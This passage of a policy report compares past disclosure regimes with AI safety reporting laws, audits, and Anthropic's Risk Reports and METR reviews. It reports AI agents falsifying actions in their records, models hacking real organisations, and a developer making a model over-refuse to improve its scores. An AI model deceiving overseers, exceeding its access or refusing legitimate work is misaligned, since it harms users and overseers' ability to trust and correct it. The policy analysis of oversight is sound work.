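One clear benefit of the report cards was that teaching hospitals, which the researchers used as a stand-in for good ones, began treating more of the sickest patients. This suggests that patients or their doctors were choosing hospitals more carefully. The study covers at most the first four years, and after that weak surgeons might have stopped operating and others might have improved. When the researchers used only neighbouring states for comparison, the harm to sicker patients remained, but the rise in hospital spending was no longer statistically significant.

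An AI developer could improve its figures in a similar way. If readers judged it on how often its model gave dangerous answers about biology, it could make the model refuse almost anything that mentioned a virus. This would improve its score but deprive vaccine researchers of a useful tool. Dranove and colleagues suggest that hospitals report on everyone with an illness, not only those who have an operation. Similarly, AI developers could report how often their models refused legitimate requests alongside how often they answered dangerous ones.

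### Audits of very large online platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act is closest in subject to an annual AI safety report. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year, they must assess risks such as illegal content and harm to children, reduce those risks, and hire an independent auditor to check their compliance. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) describes long-standing doubts about the platforms' own data, which led to calls for outsiders to verify the data.

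KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts the auditors' opinions in the first two rounds. KPMG is TikTok's auditor, so it has an interest in the system looking useful.

| | 2024 audits | 2025 audits |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms and search engines covered | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |
| Opinions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
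| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The fall in negative opinions on individual duties may mean that platforms obeyed the law better in the second year. But these percentages leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion, and four platforms were new to the audits. The overall opinions are even less informative, because almost every company got a negative one and readers can't use them to tell which platforms were more careful.

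Auditors also treated similar situations differently. In 2025, X's auditor gave no negative opinion on any single duty, but gave the platform a negative overall opinion because the European Commission had so many investigations open. Facebook and Instagram's auditors responded to open investigations by giving no overall opinion.

#### What the auditors judged and what they left out

Auditors were strictest about duties with a clear test. In 2025, platforms did worst on the duty to promptly tell users who reported content what the platform had decided and how to challenge the decision, with 43% of audits negative.

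Auditors were much gentler on the broad duties to assess and reduce risks to society. In the first round, X was the only company to receive a negative opinion on these duties, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) from the DSA Observatory, a research group that tracks the law. Auditors checked whether a platform had a documented process, had linked each risk to a countermeasure and had its paperwork in order. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) criticises them for being reluctant to interpret the law or examine the risks in depth, especially those from the systems that recommend content. Without an agreed standard, auditors of AI developers would probably also check only whether a developer had assessed a risk, not how well.

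In the 2026 round, auditors again left out many of the most disputed subjects. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, report that KPMG did not assess TikTok's measures on protecting minors, transparency or tools for reporting illegal content, because regulators were investigating them. Deloitte excluded seven risks from its audit of the online shop Shein for similar reasons. The auditors argued that regulators held evidence that auditors could not see. That is a fair reason for caution, but it makes an audit least useful where a regulator already suspects a problem. If AI auditors followed the same practice, a developer's worst incident of the year might be missing from its audit.

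Some auditors contradicted their clients. AliExpress, a Chinese online marketplace, rated the risk of fraud on its site as "very low". Its auditor, FTI Consulting, said AliExpress had not shown that its measures against illegal, unsafe and suspected counterfeit goods worked well enough. FTI also found for the second year running that Pornhub had failed to protect minors, but Pornhub again refused to introduce age checks across its site.

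#### Fines and changing formats

Regulators have more power than auditors. The Commission fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million in May 2026 for an inadequate risk assessment. That November, it also reached the preliminary view that Temu's safeguards were too weak, for example because a trader whose shop Temu had closed could keep selling through other shops (Lewis Silkin, *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act*, 2026). According to KPMG, Temu had not published an audit report by December 2025. The Commission built the case through its own investigation, but the yearly duty to assess risks gave it a rule to enforce.

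The Commission's first fine on a very large platform was €120 million against X. The reasons included misleading "verified" badges and restrictions on researchers' access to data, according to *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026). X's human reviewers spent an average of only 53 to 79 seconds on each badge application. Readers can learn more about whether a safeguard works from a figure like that than from a statement that X has a review process.

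The yearly reports have also become harder to compare. In 2026, Meta merged its Facebook and Instagram risk assessments, cut their total length by 45% and changed how it ranked risks. Scott and Jahangir name five other services that also changed their scoring. KPMG found that some platforms' first reports left out their estimates of how likely each risk was and how much harm it would do. The law required annual reports but did not standardize their format enough for readers to see whether a risk had grown.

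It is unclear whether European users are safer. Scott's *The EU's Online Safety Moonshot Is Losing Altitude* (2026) found few meaningful improvements since early 2024. He blames slow national governments and cuts to research funding, among other things, and thinks the law needs years to show results. No similar group of platforms was exempt from the law, so a study like the one on mines would be difficult. The Commission plans to finish its own evaluation by November 2027, according to *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

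### Which conditions frontier AI meets

Reports seem most likely to improve conduct when the harm happens often enough to be counted, some readers can act on the figures, and someone outside the company has checked them.

| | What readers could count | Who could act | Where the figures came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines | Citations and injuries | Managers, investors, inspectors | Federal inspectors, and injury reports from mines |
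| Toxic releases | Pounds of each chemical | Managers, regulators, local people | The plants themselves |
| Heart surgery | Deaths after an operation | Patients, doctors, hospitals | State agencies, from clinical data |
| Online platforms | Some duties, such as prompt replies | The European Commission | Platforms, checked by auditors they hired |

Heart surgery reporting met all three conditions, but sicker patients still did worse, at least at first. A fourth condition is that companies cannot improve their figures by choosing which cases count.

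Frontier AI partly meets the first condition. Unauthorised actions by agents, failures of misuse filters, late notices and broken promises can be counted. But there are few frontier developers, and serious incidents are rare. To detect a 13% fall like the one in mining injuries, a regulator would need about 870 incidents in the year before a reporting rule began. This assumes independent incidents, equal exposure in both years and the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall). The invented Company A had 12 incidents. The whole industry might produce enough minor incidents to measure such a change, but probably not enough serious ones.

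A rule that covered every frontier developer at once would also leave no uncovered developers to compare them with. Auditors could partly solve this by tracking some measures without publishing them. If the published figures improved and the unpublished ones did not, the developers might be working on their scores more than on safety. Christensen and colleagues did a similar check on the minor citations that mine owners did not have to disclose.

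Whether the second condition is met depends on who reads the reports. A bank that buys coding agents will care whether they delete files, but has less reason to care whether the same model could help a stranger make a pathogen. Investors may also react weakly when AI is a small part of a company's business. In mining, share prices generally fell more after danger notices from mining firms than after those from companies in other industries that owned mines. For severe risks to the public, the most important reader is therefore a regulator that can demand changes.

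Frontier AI is furthest from meeting the third condition, because developers produce most of the figures themselves. Without outside checks, those figures would be more like the toxics reports than the mine citations. The Gujarat case showed that hiring an auditor is not enough if the auditor depends on the company for work.

An annual report can track minor incidents and a developer's conduct, but it can hardly show that improvements in either made a catastrophe less likely. In mining, citations and injuries fell together, which is some reason to treat citations as an early warning. Nobody has established a similar link between minor AI incidents and catastrophes.

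Even the mining study can't show that the reporting rule prevented another disaster like Upper Big Branch, because US mines had only five disasters between 2000 and 2014. An AI catastrophe might be rarer still. If the chance of one were 2% a year and the reports cut it to 1%, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 90% with the reports and 82% without them. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be only weak evidence that the reports had worked.

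## What the law requires developers to report and have audited

None of the main laws on frontier AI requires an annual safety report with both standard measures and an outside check. California and New York require developers to publish their safety rules and report serious incidents, but not to hire an auditor. Illinois adds a yearly audit from 2028. The European Union has the most powerful regulator, which receives most of its information in confidence.

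| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the full duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with yearly revenue over $500 million | Same | Same | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Published | Safety framework; a report with each release | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to deal with risks |
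| Government only | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports | Same | Same | Full framework, model reports, incident reports |
| How often | Framework review yearly; internal-use summaries every three months or on another schedule; incidents within 15 days | Same, but incidents within 72 hours | As in New York, plus a yearly audit | Model report by release, then every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions; framework assessment yearly |
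| Who checks | No routine outside check | No routine outside check, but a state office can write further rules | An auditor the developer hires | The EU's AI Office, and outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 |

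### What the three states have in common

The state laws share most of their wording because New York and Illinois largely copied California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Legislators agreed to align it with California's law, and she signed the changes in March 2026. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's threshold for catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It does not limit coverage by what a model's computing cost. Some descriptions of the law are still wrong, including a law firm's comparison on Mondaq, which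 says that New York counts a risk as catastrophic only if it threatens 100 people and covers only models with computing costs over $100 million.

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework must cover, including danger thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and internal use. The developer decides what to promise on each. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The law therefore allowed xAI to drop its numerical limit on lying in June 2026, as long as it gave a reason.

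With each new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators would meet the last requirement by saying so. A system card can serve as the report.

This duty applies only when a developer makes a model available to others, so it would not have covered the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The state would learn about such a model from the confidential summaries that developers send it about risks from internal use. In California, developers send these every three months unless they specify another "reasonable schedule". In New York, the regulator has to agree to any other schedule.

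### Which incidents count

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours in New York and Illinois, and within 15 days in California. California's 15 days begin when the developer "discovers" the incident, and a company might claim that it discovered nothing until its investigation ended. Illinois's 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. New York's 72 hours run from that point "or" from a determination that an incident has occurred, so a company could argue for the later of the two.

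The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline, and it is nearly identical in all three states. Theft or alteration of model weights, or loss of control of a model, counts only if someone dies or is injured. Catastrophic harm also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

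OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal probably meets none of these conditions. Nobody was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and OpenAI has not reported that the agent deceived it. OpenAI knew about the breach for at least 29 days before telling the Australian government, which is longer than any of the three deadlines, but they probably would not have applied. The Hugging Face attack is a harder case because some of the agents falsified actions in their records, and the test was meant to measure hacking skill, not deception. OpenAI would still have had to decide whether the deception showed a material rise in catastrophic risk.

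Outsiders may never learn what it decided, because incident reports are exempt from public records laws. The states will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Because the laws cover so few developers and define incidents so narrowly, these totals could be close to zero even in a bad year.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe the law as part of an "emerging patchwork" of state laws, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) emphasises the template the three states share. The second description fits the texts of the laws better, because a developer that complies in California will already have done most of what Illinois requires, apart from the audit.

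The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must show competence, including experience working with people who know frontier AI safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The developer still picks and pays the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there.

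The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of anything the developer published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. The act doesn't explicitly give the auditor a right to test models or interview staff. An auditor could argue that both are necessary, but would be in a stronger position if the contract granted these rights.

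The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the act on frameworks and disclosure. It must explain each material deviation, give the rationale, and include any recommendations for better compliance. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real power. The auditor describes the methods and evidence, names everyone who worked on the audit, discloses their conflicts of interest, and signs the report.

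Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a high-level summary of the findings, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers try a practice audit before then.

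#### What the auditor might not check

The audit covers only one section of the act, and the duty to report incidents is in another. An auditor can still examine how a developer handles incidents, because the developer must follow its own framework, which has to describe how it identifies and responds to them. But a developer with a vague framework could get a clean audit opinion even if it had failed to report an incident to the state.

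This may be a drafting mistake. The act lets developers follow an equivalent federal law instead, but only if that law requires audits of both risk assessments and incident reporting. Illinois would require a federal audit to cover something its own audit does not clearly cover.

The auditor also does not have to decide whether the framework is strict enough, or check promises made outside it. Larkfield, the invented developer, promised to monitor 95% of its agents' work but monitored only 71%. If it made that promise in its annual report but not in its framework, an Illinois auditor would have no duty to mention the shortfall. The same would apply to Anthropic's more detailed voluntary policy if the company kept it separate from its legal compliance document.

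#### What the state can see and punish

The state has no clear right to the unredacted audit report. The act lets the agency and the Attorney General see the report on request, but "with redactions". It also exempts any unredacted audit reports the state holds from public records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some of them, perhaps in a lawsuit. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. A simpler rule would have given officials the full text and let the developer redact only the public copy.

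The Attorney General can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include skipping the audit, failing to report an incident and breaking the company's own framework. A bad audit opinion carries no automatic penalty, but it would help the Attorney General prove a case. These fines are small for these companies. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a reasonably thorough audit would cost $1 million or more, so a developer might save money in the first year by skipping it and paying the fine. Bad publicity is probably a stronger deterrent than the fines.

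#### No standard measures

California's legislators declared in SB 53 that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary, and New York's used almost the same words, but neither law defines any measures or tests. Illinois requires developers to publish the risk summaries for each release in a machine-readable format, which would help researchers collect them, but doesn't specify what the files should contain. Two developers could comply while using different tests, thresholds and names for the same risk.

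The audit doesn't make developers' safety commitments comparable. Suppose one developer's framework promises to monitor 95% of agents' work and another's promises 40%. If both keep their promises, both can receive the same opinion of substantial compliance. A reader would have to compare the two frameworks to discover that one developer had promised more than twice as much, and even then the developers might have counted the work differently.

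New York could set a common reporting format most easily, because its law creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that can write rules and consider further reporting requirements. The office could, for example, require every developer to report incidents per million monitored agent-hours under one counting rule. Illinois and New York charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws, so the regulators don't rely entirely on the state budget to staff this work.

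#### Staff who talk to the auditor

SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against staff responsible for critical safety risks who report a serious danger or a breach of the law. But it protects these staff only if they report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or over the problem. It does not protect reports to an outside evaluator such as METR. New York's amended act has no whistleblower section of its own.

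Illinois has a rule much like California's, but it also amends the state's general whistleblower law to protect any employee who discloses a violation of the act in good faith. This provision does not limit who may receive the disclosure, so it could cover an employee who tells an auditor about a hidden breach. It would not clearly protect someone who discussed a worrying experiment that broke no rule, as safety researchers often need to do.

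### The European Union's model reports

The EU's AI Act covers more models than the state laws because its threshold is a tenth of theirs. Providers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The act leaves the details largely to the safety and security chapter of the code of practice.

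A company that signs the chapter gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, a model report by the time it releases a model. In the report, the company explains its risk assessment, its safeguards and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. For its most capable models, the company updates the report at least every six months, unless an exception applies, such as when nothing relevant has changed. It also assesses its framework every year and tells the AI Office where it failed to follow the framework and why. This assessment is the closest existing equivalent to the proposed list of deviations, but the public doesn't automatically see it. The company has to publish summaries of its framework and model reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

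Signatories also agree to have independent outside evaluators assess their models. A signatory can skip this if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator. The evaluators test only the model's risks, whereas an Illinois auditor would check whether the whole company kept its promises.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the AI Act and show the Commission by other means that it complies.

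Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines. For a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum fine is $300 million, a hundred times the highest penalty for a single violation in New York or Illinois. The AI Office can also reject a company's account of a risk, which auditors in Illinois cannot do. But European law does not set standard measures either. The code specifies what companies' risk assessments should cover and how rigorous their tests should be, but it does not require all companies to run the same tests.

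### The FRONTIER Act in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting) in the House on 23 July 2026. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill's requirements increase with the size of the developer and include model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports.

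Its audit could be more demanding than Illinois's. An independent organisation would have to determine that a company's safety protocols are rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. This would address Gallagher's objection that a company can pass an audit by writing easy rules. But unless someone first defined an acceptable level of risk, it would also strengthen TechNet's complaint that auditors must make subjective judgements.

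OpenAI supports the bill's audit requirement but has not endorsed the whole bill. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, told lawmakers about this support at a roundtable in Washington. It was the first time the company had backed a federal mandate for third-party assessments.

The main dispute is over the bill's effect on state laws. As introduced, the bill would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers about disclosing risks, hiring outside auditors or reporting incidents. All three state laws cover disclosure and incident reports, and Illinois's also requires audits. It is unclear whether the Illinois audit requirement would count as new, because the state enacted it before the bill but the audits don't start until 2028.

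On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would set a national minimum instead. States could keep laws that protect people more than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but the full text had not come out by the end of November. Somebody would have to decide which laws are "more protective", which won't always be obvious. For example, a state might have a shorter deadline for reporting incidents but a narrower definition of an incident.

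Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, wants a consistent standard because companies struggle with differing state rules. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government but opposes a broad ban on state laws. He said of a proposed temporary ban, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Schruers has a weaker case on frontier safety than on other AI rules because the three state laws are so similar. His case would be stronger if more states passed frontier safety laws with their own definitions.

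#### Pressure from the White House

The Trump administration has tried to discourage state AI laws without waiting for Congress. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal law already overrides conflicting state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC, a civil liberties group, says the agency lacks the power to do this. These measures are not statutes and do not by themselves repeal any state law.

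Political pressure can still stop a bill. Fiefia's Utah proposal resembled SB 53, requiring public safety plans and incident reports within 15 days. It passed a House committee without opposition, but the White House called it "unfixable" in a letter and it died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Illinois enacted its stricter law five months after the letter.

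If Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act before the new session begins in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). That makes a broad ban on state laws less likely, though a federal bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

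### What a stock-exchange listing would add

A company whose shares trade on a US exchange must file an annual report, known as a 10-K, with the SEC. It describes the main risks to the business, significant lawsuits and how the company manages cybersecurity. Senior executives certify it, and investors can sue over misleading statements. A listing would therefore expose a developer to investor lawsuits, whereas neither New York's nor Illinois's AI law lets private citizens sue over violations.

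A listed company must also file a notice within four business days of deciding that a cybersecurity incident is material. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta already work under these rules. The rules would matter more for OpenAI and Anthropic because nearly all their business depends on AI, so a serious model failure is more likely to affect their share price.

But securities law protects investors, and "material" means important to a reasonable investor. A model that slightly raises the chance of a pandemic might not affect profits until the pandemic happens. A company can also satisfy much of the duty to describe risks with general warnings that its models may cause harm. The accounting firm that audits the 10-K examines the financial statements and doesn't check whether a biology test was sound. The reporting rule for mines worked partly because Congress specified which safety figures companies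 had to include. Ordinary securities filings contain no such figures for AI developers, though Congress could require them.

### SB 53's first year

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. *Trust but Verify*, a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), describes the law as a way out of a dilemma. If governments regulate AI too early, they may lock in bad rules, but if they wait for better evidence, people may suffer serious harm first. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose information that lawmakers can use when writing later laws.

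The report calls the law a critical first step and credits it with inspiring the laws in New York and Illinois. It is mainly a guide for the officials implementing the law, and it treats some basic questions as open: which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how the state should sort incident reports by urgency. It also concludes that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The Medicare breach supports that last point, because it probably fell outside SB 53's definition.

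After working on the report, some contributors moved to organisations with a direct interest in the law. One writer now works at Anthropic and another at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Dean Ball, who was on the advisory group, has joined OpenAI. People with this expertise are scarce, but these connections are relevant when weighing the report's support for letting companies design their own practices.

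SB 53 has so far relied more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports it receives, but the act gives it no power to inspect a developer or demand test records. The Attorney General can sue, and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was an obvious early test. The act excuses a false statement about compliance if the company made it reasonably and in good faith, which might protect OpenAI's claim that it had followed its framework. That excuse does not cover breaking the framework, so a court would still have to decide what OpenAI's table of safeguards required. The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating.

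The law did turn that argument from a complaint about a broken promise into a legal question. It also led xAI to publish a new framework just before the start date, and it requires companies to explain material changes that they could once have made without telling anyone. It is much harder to tell whether any of this made models safer after one year, with no earlier comparable reports.

From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly totals of the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports. The incident totals will be anonymous, so if they show a problem, the public won't know which developer is involved. The state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definition of a frontier developer, taking into account whether outsiders can check which companies it covers.

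## What developers publish and let outsiders check by choice

Anthropic comes closest of the frontier developers to publishing the proposed safety report voluntarily. Its competitors mostly publish a document with each release and decide for themselves what to include. In 2026 a few companies also let outsiders examine unreleased models and internal records, and two promised much deeper access. Developers have made the least progress on standard measures, because no company can create them alone.

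### Anthropic's Risk Reports

In its system cards, Anthropic mainly assesses what each new model can do. In February 2026, it published the first of its Risk Reports, which cover abilities, safeguards and possible routes to catastrophe together and give an overall level of risk. It published a report on its Mythos Preview model in April and a second general report, 186 pages long, on 14 August. Anthropic had promised a report every three to six months and has kept to that schedule.

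Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 8 July, requires Anthropic's reports to cover every model the company offers to the public. They must cover an internal model only if its risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those in earlier reports. Any model doing large-scale research without human direction automatically meets this threshold. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model meets the threshold, instead of waiting for the next report.

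Most of the nine parts of an annual safety report have some counterpart in this policy. Anthropic must give test results and safeguards for each model, describe noteworthy departures from the safeguards in its previous report, and list the goals it missed. It must also review whether its internal deployment decisions since the last report still seem reasonable. If it believes AI is creating a high level of risk across the industry, and argues that its own models add little to that risk, it must compare itself with its competitors and say what it did to warn the public. But the policy does not require a count of incidents or of the times someone stopped a release.

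The August report shows why a series of reports is useful. Anthropic had switched off its bioweapon filters on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers, and 133 million conversations took place there without the filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The February report had overlooked these platforms. Anthropic has now raised its rating of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that a few contractors had obtained an access key and used models, including Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work for several weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip, not from its own monitoring.

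In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that he was wrong to doubt that the reports would be worth much, because Anthropic revealed a good deal that it could have kept private, some of it alarming. The disclosures included several training mistakes and a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic also described "Model 2", an internal model that it does not plan to release and that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. The public would not normally have learned about this model from a system card.

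It is harder to tell from the reports whether risk is rising. Anthropic rates risk in words, and its policy attaches no numbers to them. In August it rated the risk from misaligned models "low", although its argument pointed to "very low", because it was not sure the argument was right. That caution is sensible, but it means that a reader who sees a higher rating in a later report can't tell whether the models became more dangerous or Anthropic became more cautious. Between the two general reports, Anthropic also reworded its threshold for automated research, in April, and its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, in May.

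Anthropic's own measures also differ on how far Model 2 is ahead of Mythos 5. On a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. On Anthropic's general index of ability it was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. He suspects that Anthropic trained Model 2 for internal work and neglected its general skills. Outsiders have no other company's results on the first test, so they have little basis for judging the 62.8% score.

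Two gaps matter more. Mowshowitz objects that cyberattacks are not among the main dangers in the reports, even though the industry's models were caught hacking in 2026. The other gap is timing, because the August report describes the position on 15 July and Anthropic started searching its test records on 23 July. It found that Claude models had broken into real organisations, beginning in April, as the office of Representative Greg Casar recounts in a letter to the company. Anthropic may add later events to a report, but its policy does not promise a complete account of them.

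### When outsiders review the reports

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only if a report both covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if it could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. A report is significantly redacted if its public version omits so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. Anthropic decides whether the first condition is met. The second is met if the chief executive, the officer in charge of the policy, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust thinks so. The trust is a body of outside trustees Anthropic set up to keep the company to its public mission.

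Because a review is required only when both conditions hold, Anthropic could redact most of a report on a model just below the threshold without one. It could also publish a full report on a model far above the threshold, and nobody would have to check whether the evidence in it was accurate.

Anthropic may be close to the threshold. METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The policy uses a different baseline, the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much to research, so METR's estimate doesn't settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Since it may be close, it is awkward that Anthropic itself decides whether it has.

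The trust can also request a review. Anthropic gave it that power on 29 April, along with the power to approve the reviewers. According to Mowshowitz, the trust did not request one for the August report.

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports anyway, starting with a pilot in October 2025. Its review of the February report's section on automated research came out on 8 May 2026. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no" and had ignored the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research.

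Anthropic planned to revise the section, and METR wrote a second review that took the expected changes into account. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

The review was useful because it showed that Anthropic had reached a defensible answer on poor evidence, which few readers could have discovered themselves. But it came out more than two months after the report and did not cover Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had built by then. Part of METR's reasoning would also fail for a model like Model 2, because the lack of public reports about what a model can do is no reassurance if only Anthropic's staff can use it.

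A compulsory review would be faster and broader. Anthropic would send reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board and ask them for public comments within 30 days. The reviewers would see almost everything, judge whether the redactions were fair, and be free to publish criticism that left out confidential details. Anthropic may not choose a reviewer with a financial interest in the company, and should avoid one whose income depends entirely on AI developers. These terms are stronger than the Illinois law requires, but they have not yet applied to anyone.

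Anthropic also promises that about once a year a third party will check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This check is closer to an audit of deviations, but it covers only procedure, and the policy does not say that Anthropic will publish the result.

### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

The fictional Larkfield report listed last year's promises next to their outcomes. Anthropic does something similar with its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic describes these as goals "against which we will openly grade our progress" rather than hard commitments, and says it will try not to lower a goal merely because it is failing to meet it. Old versions stay online, so anyone can check whether a goal has been lowered.

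In April, Anthropic announced that it had met two goals by launching a set of ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how keeping data for different periods could improve its safeguards. Anthropic could meet both goals without making anything safer. It then replaced the first with more detailed goals for the projects themselves. Readers should learn more from these.

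Anthropic also wants its own staff to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programme, who are paid for the flaws they report. This aim is easier to test, because an outsider could compare the two groups' results over the same months.

Anthropic has admitted lapses and then loosened the rule. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It said the extra days had improved the tests, and it extended the interval to six months. The delay was trivial and the reason plausible, but under the new interval a developer could take almost three months longer than Anthropic did and have nothing to disclose.

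### Reports from other developers

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI publish system cards or model cards when they release models. For some models, Google also publishes a separate report on the dangers its safety framework covers. These documents can be detailed, but OpenAI can publish an excellent card and still have no regular place to report what its internal agents did that year or which promises it did not keep.

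xAI could switch to a new version of SWE-Marathon between its July and August 2026 cards because nothing required the two to match. In 2024, Meta split its account of Llama 3.1's chemical and biological weapons tests between two documents. The model card gave them a sentence, while a separate paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, described how Meta ran them and what it found.

Microsoft publishes an annual Responsible AI Transparency Report, which first appeared in May 2024. The report describes how the company governs, tests and monitors its AI products, with selected cases from a wide range of them, but it has no fixed table of results that readers could follow from year to year.

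METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published on 19 May 2026, is the nearest thing to a comparison of several developers by one outsider. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and see private evidence about how each company controls its agents. METR asked what harm the agents could do inside a company, why they might try and whether they would get the chance. The companies could decide which private facts METR disclosed but had no control over its conclusions. METR put its analysis of each company in a private report, so the public learned more about the four as a group than about which was the most careful.

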